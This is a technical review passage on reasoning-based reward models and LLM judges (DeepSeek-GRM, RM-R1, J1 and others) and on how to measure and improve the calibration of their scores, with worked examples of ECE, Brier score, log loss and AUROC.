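DeepSeek-GRM's average score is 0.9 points higher than that of the best alternative, and reinforcement learning accounts for 1.1 points of its score. The average falls to 67.5 without principles but only to 68.7 without the rejection step, so reinforcement learning can make up for most of what that step provides. Sampling 32 judgments and adding up their scores raises the average to 71.0, and using a second model to discard the worst judgments raises it to 72.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o.

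The averages combine very different results. DeepSeek-GRM is 11 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model on RMB and 7 points behind it on correctness. On pairs of computer programs it scored 50.1%, about chance, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.8%. DeepSeek-GRM often couldn't find the solution itself, but it could check an answer against one. When the team supplied a reference solution, its accuracy rose to 86.6% on programs and 91.6% on all correctness pairs.

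### RM-R1, Reward Reasoning Models and J1

Three other systems, all with longer reasoning, appeared in May 2025. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model first classifies the request. For a maths, coding or knowledge question, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat request, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. Before reinforcement learning, the model is trained to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models that had seen the right verdict. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 85.8% on RewardBench before any of this training, 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 91.4% after the full procedure.

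One of the paper's examples compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model trained only by reinforcement learning chose the longer list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly chose the other answer, on the grounds that the list included symptoms, such as vision loss, that are not typical. That reason is questionable, since the disease can damage the retina. In training, a judgment like this would still have earned the full +1 because its verdict was correct.

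The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skip the imitation stage. They start from versions of Qwen that had already learned to write long reasoning from the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model reads two answers and must choose one. The 420,000 training pairs include existing preference data, pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and pairs in which a program had found one answer correct and the other incorrect.

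Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Llama models, mainly to compare two answers, and showed it each pair in both orders. In one variant, the model earned a reward only if it was right both times. With this reward, swapping the answers changed 28.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts on the PPE correctness pairs, down from 36.8%.

The table compares the largest model each team trained with reinforcement learning. The last two rows cover parts of the PPE correctness set, competition maths (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

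| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 | Reward Reasoning Model | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers read at once | one or more | two | two | two (one in a variant) |
| Result | score for each | verdict | verdict | verdict (scores in variants) |
| Reward, right / wrong | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| Examples for reinforcement learning | 237,000 | under 100,000 | 420,000 | 22,000 |
| Parameters | 27 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
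| RewardBench | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| MATH pairs | 68.8 | – | 94.3 | 86.0 |
| GPQA pairs | 55.6 | – | 67.4 | 65.9 |

J1 used the least data but the largest model, so the table can't show which recipe is best. RewardBench scores are also a poor guide to how well a model judges mathematics. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that doesn't write critiques, scores 93.8% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, but 46.2% on the MATH pairs, which is worse than guessing.

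Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for good verdicts. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) sampled several judgments per example from a 72-billion-parameter model, kept those with correct verdicts, and trained smaller models to imitate them. An extra loss term raised the probability of the correct verdict token relative to the incorrect one. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% on RewardBench, up from 79.7% before training. This method has the same basic weakness as reinforcement learning from correct verdicts, because a judgment with a correct verdict enters the training data even if its critique is flawed.

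*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) extended the method to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its reward model reads the record of an agent's steps, then writes out its own reasoning, a short critique of flaws in the agent's logic and tool use, and a score. The developers used 28,000 examples for fine-tuning and 90,000 for reinforcement learning.

### What each format teaches about scores

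A pairwise verdict does not score either answer, so *Reward Reasoning Model* runs a tournament among the answers and computes Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings are relative to the group, so the best of eight wrong answers still gets a high rating. Comparing each of 32 answers with every other takes 496 judgments, while a knockout tournament takes 31 but produces only a winner. In a test with eight answers to each maths problem, the 32B model picked a correct answer 90.3% of the time with Elo ratings and 90.0% with a knockout.

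J1's pointwise variant reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 therefore get the same reward as 9 and 1, or 3 and 2. The Bradley–Terry loss ties the gap between two scores to the probability of a preference, but a reward for correct ranking fixes only their order, so the scale carries over from how the starting model already used scores like "8 out of 10". Training on the same pairs produced a different scale when another variant scored both answers side by side. Its scores clustered on a few values with wide gaps, while the pointwise scores were closer together.

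Pointwise scoring removes the effect of answer order, but the pointwise model is no better than the pairwise model at telling which answer is correct. The 70B pairwise model changed its verdict on 21.9% of the PPE correctness pairs when the answers swapped places, and the pointwise model gave tied scores on 13.7%. If every flip and every tie counts as an error, the pointwise model is right on 65.0% of pairs and the pairwise model on 61.2%. If a coin toss settled the ties instead, the pointwise model would be right on about 72%, while the pairwise model is right on 72% or 73%, depending on the order.

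Of these rewards, only DeepSeek-GRM's rule for single answers ties a score to a fixed standard, but it doesn't train the model to give calibrated scores. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that an answer is correct. By that estimate, a score of 1 earns +1 60% of the time and −1 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. A score of 0 averages −0.2, and any other score always earns −1. The best policy is therefore to output 1, which doesn't show the model's uncertainty. Training it to output 0.6 requires a different reward.

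### When reasoning improves the verdict

Published models differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show what reasoning contributes. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a control, a second set of models with the same starting weights and training pairs that were trained to give the verdict immediately. The figures are accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
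|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, immediate verdict | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, reasoning first | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B, immediate verdict | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 32B, reasoning first | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on maths and code by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger. Its effect on other categories was mixed. The larger model lost 4.0 points on Chat Hard and the smaller one lost 4.8 on safety, but neither loss occurred in the other model.

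Some differences of this size could be chance. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1's usual reward (1 or 0) with a version that gives −1 for a wrong verdict, and the penalty version scored slightly lower. But standard GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both versions produce the same advantages. If six of eight verdicts are right, for example, each right verdict gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73 under either reward. If the team used that form, any difference between the two runs is noise. Accuracy differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on a set of 205 pairs. The gains on maths and code are therefore convincing, but the losses on chat and safety are only suggestive.

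Chen and colleagues ran a similar control but got a different pattern of results. RM-R1 beat a model trained on the same data to give only the verdict by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, where RM-R1 scored 73.0%. RMB is mostly not about maths or code, so reasoning seems to have helped with ordinary requests too. However, Zhang, Cao and colleagues measured 75.0% on RMB for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, RM-R1's starting model. If the two teams ran the test the same way, both kinds of training lowered the model's RMB score, and reasoning prevented most of the drop that verdict-only training caused.

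Writing a critique alone is also not enough for maths and code, since DeepSeek-GRM scored only 50.1% on programs. The models that do well on maths solve the problem before judging. Reward Reasoning Models started from models already trained to do this, and RM-R1's prompt instructs the model to do it. Chen and colleagues trained versions with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy rose with the limit.

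Reasoning helps least in predicting which answer people will prefer. On the PPE votes, the 70B version of J1 scored 66.3%, barely above the 65.9% of the Llama model it started from. DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model, which has 27 billion parameters and writes no critique, scored 68.3%. Many of these votes presumably depend on tone, length or taste, which don't call for reasoning.

J1 writes about 500 tokens for each comparison, so it makes sense to use reasoning only where it helps. On the 32B figures above, an immediate verdict for the two chat categories and reasoning for the other two would average 92.6%, compared with 91.2% for reasoning throughout. That estimate is biased upward because the better method for each category was chosen after seeing the results. All these controls use open models from 2024 and early 2025. The models of late 2026 are far stronger and may gain less from reasoning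 on problems they can now judge immediately.

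## What a calibrated score means and how to measure it

To check whether a score of 0.8 is calibrated, a developer first has to decide which event has the 0.8 probability. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs a different kind of label.

| What the score refers to | What calibration requires | Label needed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Of the answers scored 0.8, 80% are correct | Correct or incorrect, from an answer key, a test program or an expert |
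| A person prefers A to B | Of the pairs scored 0.8, people choose A in 80% | People's choices between A and B |
| The average human rating | Answers scored 4 have an average rating of 4 | Ratings of each answer, ideally from several people |
| The model's own verdict is right | Of the verdicts with confidence 0.8, 80% are right | The right verdict for each item |

The chance that an answer is correct differs from the model's confidence in its verdict, but the two are easy to confuse. In the cable example, the model's verdict on the $42 answer was "No", and its score, the probability of "Yes", was 0.0015. Its confidence in the verdict would therefore be about 0.9985. A program that treated this number as the chance that the answer was correct would accept the $42. Confidence in a pairwise verdict is even less informative about correctness, because A can be better than B when both are wrong.

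A preference probability also depends on whose preferences count. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration against a target population. Across the comparisons where a judge (a language model prompted to evaluate answers) gives probability q that the first answer is preferred, people from that population should prefer the first answer with frequency q. The definition also assumes a particular mix of comparisons, so a judge calibrated on one mix may not be calibrated on another.

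### When reviewers disagree

Suppose seven of ten reviewers prefer story A to story B. A model calibrated against individual reviewers should give A a probability of 0.7, but one calibrated against majority votes should give it a probability near 1, because a majority vote turns the split into the single label "A".

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict in a small artificial classification task, where annotators split 70 to 30 in one of three groups of examples. The team adjusted a classifier's probabilities with a standard correction fitted to majority labels. The average gap between stated probability and the majority label fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points. But the gap measured against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.26 to 9.64 points, because the correction had made the classifier more confident about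 the disputed examples too.

Measuring disagreement doesn't require many reviewers per item. If people split 70 to 30 on a certain kind of pair, then about 70% of single labels on such pairs will favour the more popular answer. On image and language benchmarks, Tao and colleagues found that a correction fitted to one randomly drawn label per example matched one fitted to the full spread of labels. This works only if nobody filters out the disagreement first. Filtering as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did makes training data cleaner, but a model calibrated on the filtered data will probably be overconfident about what the next person prefers.

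An average rating can also hide disagreement. If half the reviewers give a story 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, which nobody gave. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) therefore trains a judge to predict the share of people who would give each rating.

### Why a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability

As explained earlier, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels:

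[s(x, A) + c(x)] − [s(x, B) + c(x)] = s(x, A) − s(x, B)

In the earlier example, two answers scored 1.2 and 0.4. Putting each score through the sigmoid gives 0.77 and 0.60, which look like probabilities of being correct. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes these values to 0.14 and 0.07, but the probability of preferring the first answer is still 0.69, so both versions fit the training data equally well. The sigmoid of a single score is actually the probability that people prefer the answer to one that scores zero, and training doesn't determine how good such an answer is.

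The same network scores every prompt, so in practice the constants are not random and scores may be partly comparable across prompts, though nothing in the loss rewards this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to come from the same prompt. With enough comparisons across prompts, the separate constants would reduce to one shared constant, which would make the scores comparable. Turning them into chances of being correct would still take correctness labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise calls for a separate calibration step before such scores are used for decisions that need a real confidence.

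Doubling every score does change the loss, because it turns the difference of 0.8 into 1.6 and the preference probability of 0.69 into 0.83. The data therefore determine the scale of the differences, and a developer can check whether people choose the first answer in about 69% of the pairs to which the model gives 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends testing calibration on new pairs instead of reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

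### Four measures and a worked example

Let pᵢ be the stated probability that answer i is correct, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Four measures are common:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar probabilities into bins. For each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.
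- The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)².
- Log loss is the average of −ln pᵢ for correct answers and −ln(1 − pᵢ) for incorrect ones.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

Lower is better for the first three. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Two judges score the same 100 answers, 60 of which are correct. Judge A gives every answer 0.6. Judge B gives 0.95 to 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 0.30 to the other 50, of which 20 are correct. The last row shows Judge B with its two scores replaced by the observed fractions of correct answers, 0.8 and 0.4.

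| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.5 |
| Judge B | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.668 | 0.71 |
| Judge B, corrected | 0 | 0.20 | 0.587 | 0.71 |

B's ECE is the average of the gaps in its two groups, 0.15 in the upper and 0.10 in the lower. Its AUROC compares each of the 60 correct answers with each of the 40 incorrect ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 1,200 pairs, ties in 1,000 and scores lower in 200. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71.

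A has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help anyone choose between answers. B's scores are off but easy to fix, and they separate good answers from bad ones fairly well. Ranking the judges by ECE alone would still put A first. Training can also improve ECE without making scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in its own answers. ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model had mostly moved between a few commonly used values without learning to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

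The Brier score reflects both abilities. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct and the judge states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q = p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The term (q − p)² measures miscalibration and averages 0.016 for judge B. The other 0.20 is uncertainty that remains within B's two groups, and adjusting B's scores cannot remove it. Reducing it would require a judge that is better at telling which answers are correct.

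Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The ten wrong answers that B scored 0.95 account for 45% of its log loss, which is why B barely beats A on that measure. One wrong answer with a score of exactly 1 would make the log loss infinite, so evaluators usually keep the probabilities slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

Brier scores are hard to compare across test sets. A model that always predicts the overall share of correct answers gets a Brier score of 0.25 if half the answers are correct but 0.09 if 90% are, so a Brier score needs this baseline next to it.

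AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so correcting B leaves it unchanged. Order is enough for some decisions. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) considers a team that can review a fixed share of answers and picks those with the lowest scores. The team would pick the same answers after any adjustment that preserves the order. A team that accepts every answer scoring above 0.95 without reading it does need calibration. AUROC also averages over all the shares a team could review, so it can miss a difference at the share the team actually reviews. In one of the paper's tests on school maths, two ways of scoring the same answers had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but when only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers were reviewed, one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

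### Bins and sample size

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If all of judge B's scores went into a single bin, the average stated probability would be 0.625 and the share of correct answers would be 0.60. B's ECE would drop from 0.125 to 0.025, because the scores that are too high would cancel those that are too low.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since each holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated judge scores ten answers at 0.8, the share that is correct will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 answers, the typical gap is 0.01. A small test set can therefore make a good judge look miscalibrated, and an ECE means little without the number of answers and the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width are common, but some evaluators use bins with equal numbers of answers, because models' scores tend to fall in a narrow range, which leaves most equal-width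 bins nearly empty.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies panels of up to 174 reward models, uses them as its main measures for that reason. Afrin and Shihab (2026) do the same in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, where individual test sets had only 24 answers. Both measures still vary by chance in small samples, but unlike ECE, they don't tend to make a calibrated judge look worse than it is.

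### Ratings from 1 to 5

A judge's ratings can correlate strongly with people's and still be miscalibrated. In *GANDR* (2026), a paper on checking the claims in AI-written legal answers, two annotators rated 120 answers that a judge had also rated. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.846 with the judge's, but whenever the judge gave a 4, both annotators gave a 5. The paper attributes this to how the rubric separates 4 from 5.

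*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) uses three measures to compare a judge's ratings with human ratings. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one, and exact match is the share of answers where the two are equal. Earth mover's distance compares the distributions of judge and human ratings by how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

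Each measure can mislead by itself. Suppose people rate half the answers 2 and half 4. A judge that rates everything 3 has a mean absolute error of 1. It is calibrated, because the answers it rates 3 do average 3, but it is as useless as judge A. Its earth mover's distance is 1 because its scores lack the spread of people's ratings. A judge that gives 4 to every answer people rated 2, and 2 to every answer they rated 4, has a perfect earth mover's distance of 0 even though every score is off by 2.

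Matching the spread of human ratings can conflict with calibration. Subasic and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-5, on five datasets and found a median rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494, which didn't change when the scores were corrected. If a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 spreads its ratings as widely as people do, the answers it rates two points above average will be only about one point above average in people's ratings, so its top ratings are too high. A calibrated judge of that quality would use the ends of the scale less often than people do.

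### Calibrated overall, wrong within groups

Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.8 to 100 short answers, of which 90 are correct, and to 100 long answers, of which 70 are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the ECE is 0. But the score is 0.10 too low for the short answers and 0.10 too high for the long ones, so anyone who relies on it will accept too many bad long answers. A judge biased towards long answers, as the reward model in the Schrödinger's cat example seemed to be, could easily produce this pattern.

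Differences between subjects can be larger. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a study by the company FuturixAI of its own judge, looked at answers with uncorrected scores above 0.9. Of these, 94% were correct on a broad test of academic knowledge, 74% on programming problems, and 76% on graduate-level science questions (though there were only 49 answers in this last group). The company's explanation for the programming result is that a model can miss a rare input on which a program fails if it reads the program without running it. Even if that is right, the judge should have given lower scores to code.

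Calibration also depends on how hard the problems are. FuturixAI adjusted the judge on labelled maths answers and then used it to train a small model. The judge's scores were slightly too low across all the training problems, but on the 1,758 that the small model mostly failed, they averaged 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, overestimated the chance that a partial solution would end in a correct answer. The overestimate was larger for harder problems and weaker policies. That chance depends on which policy finishes the solution, so one score can't be right for both a strong policy and a weak one. Models also misjudge difficulty when they rate their own answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model whose accuracy fell by 39.1% on a harder maths test, while its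 average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

A developer can split a test set by subject, length or difficulty and measure calibration on each part, although every split leaves fewer answers per bin. The split can't be based on the correctness labels, because even a perfectly calibrated judge looks overconfident on wrong answers alone, where every probability above zero is too high.

### How miscalibrated current models are

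Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration measure in any of them. Most calibration figures for reward models and judges therefore come from outside studies.

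*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of judges. They had 14 models compare the pairs in JudgeBench and measured each model's confidence in its verdict in three ways: as a written number, as the probability of the verdict token, and as the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed. The table compares some of their results with those of two other studies. The studies use different tasks and bins, so only large gaps between their results are informative.

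| Model | Readout | Score refers to | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | trained head, through the sigmoid | correct answer | 0.455 | *Calibrated Decision Rewards* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | token probability | correct answer | 0.094 to 0.211 in five domains | *Calibrated Decision Rewards* |
| Eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters | written number | correct answer | 0.393 | Afrin and Shihab |
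| GPT-4o | written number | own verdict | 0.393 | Tian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | token probability | own verdict | 0.451 | Tian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | ten repeated verdicts | own verdict | 0.471 | Tian and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | written number | own verdict | 0.121 | Tian and colleagues |

DeepSeek-R1's ECE is less than a third of GPT-4o's. This seems to be because its verdicts are more accurate, and it isn't evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is better at expressing doubt. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 76.9%. If nearly all the error is overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which is about 89% for both models.

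Some of the overconfidence may also come from the scoring. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, where guessing should give 50%. JudgeBench usually counts a verdict as an error if it flips when the two responses are swapped, which would explain such a low figure. If that rule was used here, a model's confidence in one verdict was compared with how often it got both verdicts right.

Afrin and Shihab avoid this problem by asking judges for the probability that a single answer is correct. Their eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than 0.25, and only slightly, at 0.232. The small judges also had an AUROC of 0.611, which means they could barely rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so a shifted scale is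 far from their only problem.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. It converted each model's scores for the four answers to a prompt into probabilities that each answer was the best. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to have lower ECE. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in maths because one small slip can ruin an answer. Their ECE has the same weakness as in the judge A example, because a model that gave all four answers a probability of 0.25 would get a perfect ECE of zero.

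Newer models can be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state probabilities for their own answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It had the best Brier score, 0.103, although it was not the most accurate model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. The models rated their own answers, so these results may not apply when a model judges someone else's.

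## Getting a calibrated score from a trained model

After a reward model writes a critique, its score is often close to 0 or 1, whether the critique is right or wrong, because the verdict follows from what the critique says. If the critique ends with "step 3 is wrong, so the answer is incorrect", the next token is almost certain to be "No", even if the model was nearly as likely to write that step 3 was correct. The score then reflects little of the model's uncertainty about what to write in the critique.

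Developers can get a better score from such a model without training it further. They can use the probabilities of all the possible scores instead of only the most likely one, average the scores from several critiques, and adjust the result to fit labelled answers.

### Using the whole score distribution

A model can express one verdict with several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict and compute

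score = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.05, "No" 0.30 and unrelated tokens 0.10, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. Recording only "Yes" would discard most of the information used to rank this answer against others.

For ratings, the equivalent is the mean of the distribution, which can distinguish between answers that have the same most likely rating. If two answers each get "4" with a probability of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to "5" for the first and "3" for the second, their means are 4.4 and 3.6.

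*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge rated answers separately, rated two together, or named the better of two, with and without first writing a brief explanation. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test category.

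Most of the mean rating's advantage over the most likely rating comes from ties. When GPT-4o rated answers separately on a nine-point scale without writing an explanation, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the mean still picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. The mean was also closer to human opinion on MT-Bench, a test set where several people judged many of the pairs. GPT-4o's mean squared error against the average human judgment was 0.145 with the most likely rating and 0.097 with the mean.

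Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combine the mean with a finer scale. The judge rates an answer out of 100, and TrustJudge normalises the probabilities of the possible ratings so that they add up to 1. It then computes the expected score

S′ = Σ s · P(s)

and converts it to the original five-point scale. A judge that gives 70 a probability of 0.5, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 90 a probability of 0.2 has an expected score of 77. On a scale from 1 to 5 this is 1 + (77 − 1) · 4/99, or 4.07. The paper's formula only multiplies by 4/99, which gives 3.11. That doesn't affect the order of the answers, but anyone comparing the scores with human ratings needs the full conversion.

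With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, ratings contradicted direct comparisons on 14.89% of pairs, down from 23.32%. A tie in the ratings counts as a contradiction if the comparison has a winner, so part of this drop comes from fewer ties. Wang, Song and colleagues tested consistency and accuracy, but a judge can be consistent and fairly accurate and still be overconfident.

The finer scale may add little once the mean is used. When Wang, Zhang and Choi went from a 9-point scale to a 99-point one, the accuracy of the mean on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found no score range that worked best across judges and datasets, although using the distribution usually worked better than taking the single most likely score.

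### How reasoning narrows the distribution

The mean helps only if the distribution has some spread, and reasoning removes much of it. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an explanation, and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. On the nine-point scale the judges used, those are 0.8 and 0.3 points. When GPT-4o instead named the better of two answers, explaining first reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002.

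In these tests, the narrowing often lowered accuracy as well. Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean rating on RewardBench pairs from 72.7% to 79.3%, but raised that of its most likely rating only from 69.6% to 72.2%. Some small judges, however, could not pick the better answer without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one.

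This is weak evidence against reasoning in general. The explanations were brief, Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt for each format, and most of the judges were general chat models. Reward models also need reasoning for maths and code, as the earlier results showed. It makes more sense to keep the critique and recover the model's uncertainty another way.

Newer models also become nearly certain after reasoning, at least on one related task. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate how intense a speaker's emotions were in a video. With thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni Thinking gave the rating they chose a probability close to 1. Rating emotions differs from judging answers, but a one-point difference in emotional intensity is too subtle to justify near-certainty.

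### Doubt within a critique and between critiques

A model's overall probability of accepting an answer is an average over all the critiques it might write:

P(yes) = Σ P(critique) · P(yes | critique)

A developer can sample a few critiques and average their scores, since it is impossible to list every critique the model could write. Suppose a model writes eight critiques of one answer. Six report no error and lead to a score of 0.99, while two report an error and lead to a score of 0.02. The average is about 0.75, which is far from the score that any single critique gives.

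The calculation can also separate the sources of uncertainty. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.189 here. This splits into the average variance that remains after each critique, 0.012, and the variance among the eight scores, 0.176. About 93% of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between critiques, and a token probability taken after one critique reflects none of it.

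Eight critiques give only a rough estimate. The standard error in this example is about 0.15, so another eight could easily average 0.6 or 0.9. Halving the error would take 32 critiques.

Even a precise average only estimates how often the model accepts the answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is correct. If the model hasn't learned that a certain theorem requires a positive number, all eight critiques may miss the same error and give a wrong answer an average score of 0.99. The average also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's writing is. At a temperature of zero, the eight critiques would normally be identical, so averaging them wouldn't make the score less extreme. In the JudgeBench comparison described earlier, agreement among ten of GPT-4o's verdicts was no better calibrated than the probability of one verdict token. Checking whether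 answers that score 0.75 are correct 75% of the time requires answers already labelled correct or incorrect.

Averaging probabilities before choosing a verdict can also improve accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B explain its reasoning and then choose "A", "B" or "tie", with the two answers shown in both orders. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they added the probabilities from both orders before choosing. When the two verdicts conflicted, the probabilities often still showed which preference was stronger.

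### What more critiques gain and cost

In experiments with trained reward models, averaging scores has produced modest gains in accuracy. Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores of their Critique-out-Loud models over up to 16 critiques per answer. On RewardBench, this improved accuracy only on reasoning tasks, by up to 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It did not improve best-of-N selection. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy rose steadily with more critiques only when answers were one or two sentences long. With longer answers, the 8B model's accuracy declined after eight critiques.

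DeepSeek-GRM seems to benefit more. Adding up the scores of eight judgments raised its average from 69.9% to 70.6%, and adding up 32 raised it to 71.0%. The 69.9% is for a single judgment without random sampling, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. With random sampling, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek measured 67.9% for a single judgment, which makes the gain from eight judgments 2.7 points instead of 0.7.

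Discarding bad judgments worked better than adding more. The DeepSeek team used a second model to rate how likely each judgment was to be correct, and kept the top half. With this filter, eight judgments averaged 72.0%, higher than 32 judgments without it.

The team's own Critique-out-Loud model gained only 0.3 points from sampling eight critiques. Its critiques varied a lot, but the head gave nearly the same score after each one. Sampling can't show how uncertain the model is if the score hardly depends on the critique. An ordinary judge that writes its verdicts gained 0.6 points from a simple vote over eight samples, and 1.1 points when the votes were weighted by token probabilities.

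These are all gains in accuracy. DeepSeek-GRM's total over eight judgments ranges from 8 to 80, and turning it into a probability requires fitting it to labels.

Averaging probabilities from several different models also gives overconfident models too much influence. Take two judges that are each right about 70% of the time. One gives probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01, and the other gives 0.7 or 0.3. If the first prefers answer A and the second prefers B, the average probability for A is (0.99 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.645. The average agrees with the overconfident judge whenever the two disagree, although that judge is no more accurate. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that plain averaging assumes the same calibration for every judge. One remedy is to correct each judge's probabilities before averaging. The paper instead proposes estimating each judge's reliability along with the ranking, and finds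 that one reliability value per judge is often enough.

*JudgeMoE* chooses new weights for combining the judges' scores on each example. Across 16 combinations of task and dataset, its rank correlation was on average 0.039 higher than the strongest single local judge's, and it was higher in 12 of the 16. Rank correlation measures only how well the scores order the answers, so the combined score still needs calibrating.

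### Asking the model for a probability

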